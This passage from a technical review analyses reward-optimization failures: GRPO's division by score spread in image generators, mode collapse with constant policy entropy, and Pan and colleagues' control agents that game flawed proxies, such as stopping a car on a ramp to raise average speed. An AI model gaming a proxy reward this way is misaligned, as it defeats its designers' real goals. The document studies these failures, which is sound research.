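In the first group, $\sigma$ is 200 times smaller, so each hundredth of a point counts for 200 times as much. But the differences between the scores are also 200 times smaller, so the advantages are identical and the narrow spread doesn't make the update unusually large. The update would grow as $1/\sigma$ only if the differences stayed the same while $\sigma$ shrank, which is impossible because $\sigma$ is calculated from those differences.

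The argument works better as a claim about relative influence. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives four nearly identical images as much influence on training as four images that clearly differ in quality. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point with a similar pair of groups and add that the differences within the group with the smaller $\sigma$ may be only noise.

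*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also treats each score as real quality plus random noise. The noise's share of the variation in a group's scores is its variance divided by the total variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, and real quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one group and 0.001 in another. Noise then makes up 0.01% of the variation in the first group and half in the second. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the two groups' advantages the same size, although the second group's would otherwise be about 70 times smaller.

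This helps explain why training can be inefficient or unstable, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. If all the groups have equally narrow spreads, dividing by $\sigma$ has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, and a developer could lower the rate to compensate. The exception is the KL penalty, which GRPO doesn't divide by $\sigma$, so the division weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

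Random noise also favors different images at different times, and much of its effect therefore averages out over many groups. A steady move toward darker or more saturated images requires a consistent bias in the reward model. Wang and colleagues note that the division amplifies small biases as well as noise. The bias would then determine the direction of the drift, and the division would affect its speed.

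### What happens without the division

Experiments that remove the division, mostly in language models, have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that removing the division made training more stable when nearly all the rewards in a group were the same, as happens with easy problems.

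As a counterexample, *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With the usual division, an average of 76% of the model's outputs across five runs had the correct format, while none did without it. So the division can also help balance several rewards.

For images, Sun and colleagues replaced the usual advantage with

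$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number. With $\gamma = 1$, a difference that is 200 times smaller gets 40,000 times less weight. They then rescaled the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, this method scored 0.67 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, compared with 0.54 for training with the usual advantages. On a smaller generator, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. The method changes several things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of the division.

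### Do win rates solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues' solution is to have a judge compare every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins. They argue that win rates are more spread out than raw scores, so $\sigma$ is no longer tiny.

But their method still divides by $\sigma$. If the judge ranks four images consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for both groups in the earlier table. Four nearly identical images therefore still have as much influence as four very different ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two images per prompt, dividing by $\sigma$ already keeps only the sign of the difference, so converting scores to win rates changes nothing.

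Win rates limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that exploits a quirk and scores far above the others can have an advantage of up to 2.65. If its reward is instead a win rate calculated from the same scores, with no ties, the limit is 1.53.

Wang and colleagues tested the conversion separately by training on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores. The drift toward dark images became much weaker. They still divided by $\sigma$, so the improvement may have come from limiting outliers rather than from correcting for a small $\sigma$.

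| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

In the table, converting the scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to a pairwise judge, which compares images directly, added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues call relative comparisons the key stabilizing factor. Their sample images support this for the dark style, but most of the benchmark improvement came from the better judge.

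### Could shrinking variety speed up a collapse?

If a generator's images become more alike during training, dividing by $\sigma$ could turn a slow decline into a fast one, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tests. Suppose the noise in the scores keeps a standard deviation of 0.001 while the standard deviation of real quality within a group falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The noise's share of the variance then rises from about 1% to 50%, but the advantages stay the same size. The share due to the reward model's small biases would also grow if they don't shrink along with the differences in quality. Training on those biases could make the images still more alike, which would increase the biases' share further.

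Some evidence supports this. *Part I* found that the spread of rewards fell quickly in a language model trained on easy problems. Wang and colleagues started all eight images in a group from the same noise, which probably made the images similar from the beginning.

One reason to doubt this is that when two images are nearly identical, the weight changes that would make each more likely may be nearly identical too. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so these changes would partly cancel and the update would shrink. To check, a developer could record $\sigma$ for each group before the division, along with a separate measure of quality, and see whether $\sigma$ falls before the images deteriorate.

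### Noise from the sampling process

Liu and colleagues describe another possible cause of reward hacking, unrelated to $\sigma$. When Flow-GRPO adds too much randomness to the generation steps, it leaves visible noise in the images. A reward model may score this noise as if it were fine texture, and training would then reinforce it.

Sampling noise could contribute to the results in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), where the reward was a program that reads text in images. Flow-GRPO produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds and other artifacts. The narrow reward is another likely cause, since the program doesn't score what surrounds the text. Sampling noise is a less natural explanation for dark or oversaturated images, and it can't explain the artifacts in Janus-Pro, which doesn't generate images by removing noise.

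### Both patterns in video generators

*Diffusion-DRF* shows that a reward can fail early or late even when training uses no groups and does not divide by $\sigma$. The researchers trained Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator, by backpropagating each reward's gradient. They tracked its overall score on VBench-2.0, a set of video tests covering areas such as physics, creativity and human appearance.

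| Reward | Best checkpoint's score | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.99 | |
| PickScore | 49.62 | Falls early, far below the starting model |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | Rises until about step 500, then gradually declines |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | Best checkpoint at step 1,500, collapse after about 3,000 |

The generator, the data and the use of reward gradients were the same for PickScore and VideoAlign, so the difference in results most likely comes from the rewards. PickScore was built to judge still images, which may be why it was a poor guide for video. Training with it also cut the variety of the videos roughly in half. VideoAlign was built for video, and training with it made video quality rise and then slowly fall, much as output quality does in language models.

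*Diffusion-DRF* prompts a vision-language model separately about prompt match, physical plausibility and visual quality, and trains on its answers and explanations. Scores from three runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.26. The PickScore and VideoAlign results come from single runs. If their scores vary by a similar amount, PickScore's drop of 3.4 points is clearly real, but VideoAlign's gain of 0.56 is less certain.

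A variant of *Diffusion-DRF* that used longer explanations scored 54.25 at step 1,000, 54.85 at step 2,000 and 51.89 at step 3,000. Creativity fell the most between the last two checkpoints, from 53.75 to 43.75. The researchers call this a collapse, but the readings are 1,000 steps apart, so a steady decline between them would look the same.

### Earlier work with reward gradients

Researchers saw visual artifacts from reward gradients before GRPO became common for images. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that two gradient-based methods, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced overly detailed images with high-frequency noise (fine grain that varies from pixel to pixel). ReFL averaged 1.29 on ImageReward, compared with 0.85 for Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method, but human raters ranked ReFL fourth of five methods and the reinforcement-learning method first. Zhang and colleagues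 suggested that direct access to the reward's gradient makes a generator more prone to reward hacking, though the later failures with GRPO show that reward hacking also happens without that access.

In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately simple reward, the amount of red in an image minus the average of green and blue. A plain red rectangle would get the highest possible score. When they fine-tuned a generator directly on this reward, the images became redder until they no longer looked realistic. Adding a little more red always raises the score, so the defect can build up smoothly from the first step, without the model having to discover a shortcut.

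Eyring and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator directly on a mixture of four common image rewards, including HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Its GenEval score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 when it made images in one step, and from 0.73 to 0.62 when it used four. They then froze the generator and trained a small add-on network to adjust only the starting noise, using the same rewards. This raised the scores to 0.75 with one step and 0.77 with four.

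## Why can image variety collapse while the policy's entropy stays constant?

*Mode collapse* is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few near-identical kinds. A collapsed image generator can still make attractive pictures, but a user who asks for a hundred portraits gets much the same face in all of them. Policy entropy usually falls when a language model's outputs narrow, but it cannot fall in many current image generators. The entropy that researchers can calculate for these generators measures only the random noise added at each step of generation, and developers set the amount of noise before training starts.

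### Why reward maximization narrows the outputs

Suppose a generator makes three kinds of image for the prompt "a dog in a park": close-ups, running dogs and distant views. A reward model scores them 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The average reward is highest when the generator makes only distant views. This would be true even if distant views scored just 0.001 higher than the next best kind.

A KL penalty changes the best policy. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. At the optimum, $r(x) - \beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ must be equal for all outputs, because otherwise moving a little probability toward an output with a larger value would improve the total. Rearranging gives

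$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the generator starts with 50% close-ups, 30% running dogs and 20% distant views. Only differences in reward matter, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the three weights are $0.5$, $0.3e^{0.5} \approx 0.49$ and $0.2e^{1} \approx 0.54$. Dividing by their sum gives 33%, 32% and 35%.

| $\beta$ | Close-up | Running | Distant | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
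|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.835 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 0.851 | 1.10 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 11% | 88% | 0.893 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 0.899 | 0.06 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.900 | 0 |

The penalty preserves variety only if $\beta$ is not much smaller than the gaps between rewards. If two kinds of image earn the same reward, the penalty keeps them in their original ratio. Without a penalty, every mixture of the two earns the same average reward, and random sampling can eliminate one of them.

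The table can also be read as a timeline. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe unpenalized training with an equation from evolutionary theory, where $w_k$ is the share of images of kind $k$ and $\bar r_k$ is that kind's average reward:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

If the rewards stay fixed, the solution is $w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$, which is the penalized formula with $\beta = 1/t$. Unpenalized training therefore passes through the same mixtures in order of decreasing $\beta$, reaching the row for $\beta = 0.1$ at time 10 and the row for $\beta = 0.01$ at time 100, while a KL penalty stops training partway. The log-odds between two kinds change at a constant rate, as they do for a spreading shortcut. The equation assumes that training can adjust each kind's share separately, which a real network can't do exactly.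 It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores, which could speed up the later stages.

### What entropy shows in a language model

In a language model, researchers can calculate entropy directly from the token probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless something held it up, and that performance leveled off as entropy ran out. They fitted the relation

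$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is the score on test problems, $H$ is the policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants for a given model and dataset. The score can't exceed $b - a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, the score would be 0.24 at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 0.33 at 0.3 nats, with a ceiling of 0.40.

The fit covers eleven open models trained without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. Using constants fitted to the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1%.

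Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. In the dog example, entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.10 as the rarest kind becomes more common, then falls once that kind dominates. In reasoning tasks, high advantages go mostly to likely tokens, so entropy declines almost throughout training. One remedy, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to this decline. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide in a training library's documentation, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

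But scores can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. The relation Cui and colleagues found therefore describes training without intervention.

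Entropy was also a poor guide to quality. Jin and colleagues found that its rank correlation with average benchmark score was −0.89 for coding, 0.63 for following instructions, 0.42 for AIME 2024 and 0.05 for AIME 2025. Entropy did closely track the variety of the model's responses. Lower entropy was also associated with overconfidence. Training raised the probability of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, and this effect was strongest where entropy had fallen furthest.

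A falling entropy curve indicates that a language model has fewer alternatives left to try. It doesn't show whether the answers are good or whether the model is exploiting the reward. An early fall is weak evidence of a problem, since most of the useful learning in the runs by Cui and colleagues happened during one. Entropy thresholds for flagging problems may not carry over between training recipes. Jin and colleagues turned a fall in entropy into a rise by changing GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28.

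### Why entropy can't fall in a flow-based generator

At each step of a flow-based generator such as FLUX.1-dev, the network calculates a mean $\mu_\theta$ from the current noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The randomness that Flow-GRPO adds is Gaussian noise around this mean:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + s_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

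The standard deviation $s_t$ comes from the *noise schedule*, a list of values that developers choose before training. Policy entropy in this setting is the entropy of a single step, given the noisy image that it starts from. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, prove that training can't change it:

1. The noise is Gaussian, so the log-probability of a step is $-\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\rVert^2/(2s_t^2) - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi s_t^2)$, where $d$ is the number of values in the noisy image.
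2. The sampled $x_{t-1}$ differs from the mean by exactly $s_t\epsilon$. Substituting this turns the first term into $-\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2/2$, and $\mu_\theta$ disappears.
3. Each of the $d$ values in $\epsilon$ has a variance of 1, so $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$ averages $d$.
4. Entropy is minus the average log-probability:

$$H_t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi s_t^2)$$

The weights $\theta$ don't appear in the result because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, and training changes only the mean of each step.

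A one-step generator with a single output value shows how variety can disappear anyway. Suppose the noise added in the step has a standard deviation of 1. Before training, half of the starting noises lead to a mean of −10 and the other half to a mean of +10. The reward favors +10, and training moves every mean there. The entropy of the step is 1.42 nats both before and after training, but the entropy of the finished outputs falls from 2.11 nats to 1.42 because the two clusters become one.

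The entropy of the finished images would show the collapse, but calculating it is impractical because it requires the total probability of every path of noisy images that could lead to a given picture. KL divergence from the starting generator changes during training because it depends on how far the means have moved, but it doesn't show whether they have moved closer together. The proof doesn't apply to token-based generators such as Janus-Pro, whose policy entropy can fall during training.

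Tan and colleagues give a separate argument for why variety falls. They rewrite the training objective as two KL terms, one that pulls the policy toward high-advantage images and another that they say keeps it near the previous policy. But the second term has a plus sign and training maximizes the objective, so the term pushes the policy away from the previous one. The two terms sum to the expected advantage plus a constant, so the argument restates reward maximization and adds little to the example of the three kinds of dog picture.

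### Measuring entropy in a space that reflects what people see

The training curves in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* match the proof. Entropy and the variance of the compressed representation in which the generator works both stay nearly flat. But variance falls in the pixels and in the reward model's *features*, the numbers it uses to represent an image's content.

Tan and colleagues propose *perceptual entropy* as a replacement. They decode a step's noisy sample and its mean into images, pass both through an image encoder $\phi$, and measure how far apart the features are:

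$$H_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(\mu)\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}\right] + \text{constant}$$

Perceptual entropy can change during training because the same amount of noise can make a large or small difference to what an image appears to show. Reward has been found to rise as perceptual entropy falls, following a curve of the same form as in language models.

Perceptual entropy still measures the spread within a single step, not the differences between images that grew from different starting noises. If the encoder returned the output value unchanged, perceptual entropy in the one-step generator above would stay constant while the two clusters merged. Its relationship to variety therefore needs to be tested experimentally for each generator and encoder.

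In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward, then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. They measured variety in two ways, both using features from DINO, an image encoder that played no part in the runs below. The first measure is the average distance between images. The second, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. Their method, Perc-EC, adds perceptual entropy, weighted by $\lambda$, to each image's reward.

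| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With a KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Perc-EC, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, $\lambda = 0.10$ | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

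Flow-GRPO cut the number of distinct kinds of image from about five to fewer than three. An ordinary entropy bonus did nothing to prevent this, as the proof predicts. The lighter Perc-EC setting recovered most of the variety for a small loss of PickScore and added only about 1% to the time per training step. The heavier setting lost nearly half of the PickScore gain but produced more variety than the starting model. In a blind comparison with Flow-GRPO, 20 volunteers judged the Perc-EC images more varied 82% of the time. They preferred Flow-GRPO slightly more often for quality, 43% to 38%.

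When Tan and colleagues replaced perceptual entropy with ordinary entropy in the Perc-EC reward, the DINO distance was still 0.61, compared with 0.66 for the full method and 0.54 for plain Flow-GRPO. Ordinary entropy can't carry information about variety, so more than half of the improvement may come from something other than rewarding variety. For a single image, the ordinary entropy term is just the size of the random noise, so it may have helped by adding randomness to the rewards, which would weaken the pull toward high-scoring images.

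### Rewarding rare images

*DiverseGRPO* measures variety with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images look. During training, the method sorts the images for each prompt into clusters and gives each image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images for the prompt and $n_k$ is the number in that image's cluster. If nine of twelve images show an elephant from the front and three show it from the side, the factor is about 1.15 for the front views and 2 for the side views. The larger bonus can make up for a slightly lower score from the reward model, so a rare kind of image can still receive as much total reward as a common one.

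*DiverseGRPO* also changes how the KL penalty applies across the steps of generation. Two images look much more alike when they share the early steps and separate later. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual KL penalty divides the squared shift in the mean by the noise variance, which is largest in those steps. Where the noise has four times the standard deviation, the penalty for an equal shift is one-sixteenth as large. *DiverseGRPO* removes the division for the early steps and drops the penalty for the later ones.

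The method's average DreamSim distance was 14% to 19% higher than Flow-GRPO's across two generators and two rewards, with equal or slightly better image quality scores. Flow-GRPO ran without a KL penalty because the penalty slowed its improvement too much, so the results don't show whether the method also beats a well-tuned penalty. They also omit the generators' distances before training, which are needed to tell how much of the lost variety the method saved.

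### Correcting the reward's taste

Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse in variety to bias in the reward model (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). HPS-v2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images regardless of the prompt. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy image's score, which gave them the idea of correcting the reward by shifting the prompt's representation inside the reward model.

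Their method, D²-Align, first freezes the generator and learns a shift that makes the generator's existing images score as highly as possible. It then freezes the shift and trains the generator on the corrected reward. They tested the results with DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts they built to ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev trained on HPS-v2.1. It includes DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to images.

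| Variety in | Measure | Start | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Average similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.348 | 0.251 |
| Style | Coverage of a painting collection, relative to real paintings | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.130 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 1 minus the average overlap of object positions | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| Tone | Combined spread of saturation, brightness and contrast | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.259 | 0.412 |

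All of these measures except layout compare images made from different prompts. A generator that ignores a request for dim lighting scores badly on tone, so DivGenBench partly measures how well a generator follows prompts. Tan and colleagues instead measured how much the images vary when the prompt stays the same, so a generator could do well on one test and badly on the other.

D²-Align trained its generator for 20 steps, while Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO trained for 300. Its HPS-v2.1 score also rose less, from 0.310 to 0.343, compared with 0.367 for Flow-GRPO and 0.361 for DanceGRPO. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the methods take very different kinds of steps, but gentler optimization could explain some of the preserved variety. SRPO, another method that stopped after 20 steps, beat the starting model on every measure except tone. Adding the learned shift to DanceGRPO without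 changing the rest of its training is a fairer test, and Chen and colleagues report that this also reduced the collapse.

### Comparing methods at the same reward

Methods that optimize less tend to lose less variety, so the most informative comparisons hold the reward constant. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, evaluated each training run at the first checkpoint that reached a given reward, with three random seeds per setting. They argue that the set of finished images is what matters, but that the usual KL penalty acts on the steps of generation.

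DFR adds a term to each image's reward that depends on the other images. In one version, the term is the image's average distance from the generator's current images minus its average distance from the starting model's images. Suppose the starting model's outputs are split evenly between positions 0 and 10 on a line, and the current generator produces only outputs at 10. Another output at 10 gets $0 - 5 = -5$, while an output at 0 gets $10 - 5 = 5$, so the term favors the kind of image that training has lost.

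The next table compares versions of DFR to a KL penalty alone, all on the generator SD3.5-M at a GenEval reward of 0.96. Drift is a distance between the features of images from the trained generator and those from the starting generator.

| Method | DreamSim variety | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.302 | |
| KL penalty alone | 0.174 | 119.9 |
| DFR, distance between images | 0.196 | 110.8 |
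| DFR, feature averages and spread | 0.193 | 112.0 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 0.225 | 114.5 |

The DreamSim version preserved 29% more variety than the KL penalty alone, but it was trained on a measure closely related to the one used to evaluate it. Even so, it recovered only about 40% of the variety lost with the penalty alone. DFR adds 3% to 9% to the time per step and needs more steps to reach the same reward.

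A stronger KL penalty couldn't match these results. At a reward of 0.95, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 increased variety from 0.163 to 0.184, but with $\beta = 3$ the generator could no longer reach 0.96, and with $\beta = 4$ it couldn't reach 0.95. Passaro and colleagues also found that because DFR stays close to the starting model, it preserves that model's biases along with its variety.

### Does variety collapse suddenly?

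The published curves suggest that variety falls gradually, but they aren't conclusive. Tan and colleagues describe a progressive fall in variance during training. Liu and colleagues write of a "premature collapse" under Flow-GRPO, but they also say that their own method slows the decline and that the images become obviously similar in the later stages of training. Neither study reports when the fall begins or how long it lasts. Chen and colleagues compare finished models, and Passaro and colleagues compare checkpoints chosen by reward, so neither comparison shows how quickly variety fell.

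Averaging over prompts could also hide faster changes. In the equation from *DiverseGRPO*, a prompt whose best kind of image leads by 0.05 takes ten times as long to collapse as one with a lead of 0.5, so prompts would lose their variety at different times. Tan and colleagues report variety for each prompt, but only for trained models. Detecting these faster changes would require the same measurement at closely spaced checkpoints.

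In the language-model runs by Cui and colleagues, the models lost 73% of their starting entropy in the first twelfth of training, so $w$ for the entropy curve would be a little over 8% of the run. That is close to what is usually called a sudden change, but it happened while test scores were rising fastest.

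## Why do more capable control agents switch abruptly to harmful strategies?

A control agent makes a sequence of choices, such as how hard a car should brake or when a city should tighten restrictions. A more capable agent can carry out strategies that a weaker one can't. Once such a strategy earns even slightly more proxy reward than ordinary behavior, an agent that maximizes the proxy switches to it completely, and the true reward can drop suddenly. The main evidence comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of many sizes on nine flawed rewards.

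### Nine flawed rewards in four environments

Pan and colleagues trained agents on proxy rewards in four simulated environments and then measured their true rewards. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the traffic simulator, the agent drives a few cars among others that imitate human drivers. In the COVID simulator, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing, which has five settings, in a population that resembles Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane, and in the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

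| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size? | Sharp fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
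| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell sharply at a particular size as the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

The clearest transition occurs on a highway where cars from an on-ramp try to merge. The designer wants short commutes but rewards a proxy, average speed. Smaller policies merge their car, which slows the highway traffic a little, while larger policies stop the car on the ramp. Stopping it raises the average speed because the far more numerous highway cars no longer have to make room. But the people in the stopped car never arrive, so the average commute gets much longer.

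Average speed can rise when one car stops, if the other cars speed up enough. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 24 meters per second while one car merges at 20, for an average of 23.8. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 25.5, the average rises to 24.3.

In the COVID simulator, larger policies tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. The true reward also penalizes the political damage from restricting people when they see little sign of infection.

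The glucose case shows a decline without a transition. Larger policies lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger policies' treatment still cost more overall, which made it worse for a patient who mainly needed cheap care.

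### Size is not the same as training time

All four transitions occur as model size increases, so they don't show a single agent switching strategies during training. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in Riverraid, using the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell with further training, much as it does in language models. The table lists this proxy as harmless because the true reward didn't fall as networks grew, so a proxy that is safe as model size increases can still become harmful with longer training.

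Two other kinds of added capability lowered the true reward. When cars could choose their acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. More testing in the COVID simulator, which gives the policy better information, lowered the true reward slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

Pan and colleagues identify transitions by looking at plots and watching the agents, without a numerical threshold for how sharp a change must be. If the tested model sizes are widely spaced, a gradual change could look sudden. The change in behavior on the highway is harder to explain this way, because merging and standing still are very different strategies. Even so, that change could be gradual if a policy of intermediate size blocks the ramp in some runs and merges in others.

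A weak correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't explain the harm either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once early in training and once at the policy's highest proxy reward. It was positive in most cases, and it was lower in the trained policies but still high. Among the cases they tested, it was negative only in the highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

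A proxy reward can correlate positively with the true reward even when a switch in strategy is harmful, because the correlation describes how runs of one policy differ from each other. Among runs in which every car merges, faster traffic may well go with shorter commutes. The same may be true among runs in which a car blocks the ramp, but we can't tell from either correlation which strategy is better.

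### A switch between two strategies

A small gain in capability can cause a large drop in true reward. In an invented example, an agent has two strategies, merging and blocking, and picks whichever earns more proxy reward. Merging earns a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 7, however skilled the agent is. Blocking earns a proxy reward of 10 times the agent's skill, which runs from 0 to 1, and a true reward of 2. The agent therefore switches from merging to blocking when its skill passes 0.8, and its true reward drops from 7 to 2.

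| Skill | Proxy from merging | Proxy from blocking | Choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 6.0 | Merge | 7 |
| 0.79 | 8 | 7.9 | Merge | 7 |
| 0.81 | 8 | 8.1 | Block | 2 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 10.0 | Block | 2 |

The agent switches to the harmful strategy when its skill reaches 0.8. Between 0.79 and 0.81, its proxy reward rises by 0.1 and its true reward falls by 5. The two strategies earn the same proxy reward at 0.8, so the proxy curve goes from flat to rising there without a jump. The sudden spread in the growth model of shortcuts has a different cause, which is steady reinforcement over many training steps.

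Pan and colleagues report something slightly different, a proxy reward that also rises rapidly at the transitions. There are several ways to reconcile this with the example:

- The sizes may be too far apart to show the bend. Two agents with skills of 0.75 and 0.95 would earn 8 and 9.5.
- Training may miss the harmful strategy at first. If agents keep merging until their skill reaches 0.9, the proxy jumps by 1 when they finally switch.
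- Skill may rise unevenly with network size.

Researchers could test the first explanation by training agents of more sizes near the transition. They could test the second by starting a smaller agent from the blocking strategy and checking whether blocking earns it more proxy reward than merging.

The example also holds only if blocking takes skill. It isn't obvious why a small network couldn't learn to stop a car, and Pan and colleagues don't explain why. The hard part may be discovering that stopping increases the reward, rather than stopping itself.

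An agent that acts with some randomness switches more gradually. Suppose the log-odds of blocking equal the difference between the two proxy rewards divided by a temperature $T$. With $T = 0.1$, the chance of blocking rises from 10% to 90% as skill increases from about 0.78 to 0.82. With $T = 0.5$, the same rise happens between skills of 0.69 and 0.91.

The available strategies matter too. The glucose agents can increase insulin doses in small amounts, which may be why they got worse without a transition. But the COVID agents can also move restrictions earlier in small steps, and they did show a transition, so being able to make small changes can't be the whole explanation.

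### The geometry of a decline

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric account of why the true reward can rise and then fall. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\eta$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected reward is then a simple sum:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

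The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Optimizing a reward means moving across this solid in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

In a two-dimensional example of the problem, a policy is a point in a rectangle with walls at $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The proxy is $2x + y$ and the true reward is $2x - y$, so their directions are about 53° apart. Training starts at the origin.

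| Position | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5), reaches the wall | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 2), best corner for the proxy | 4 | 0 |

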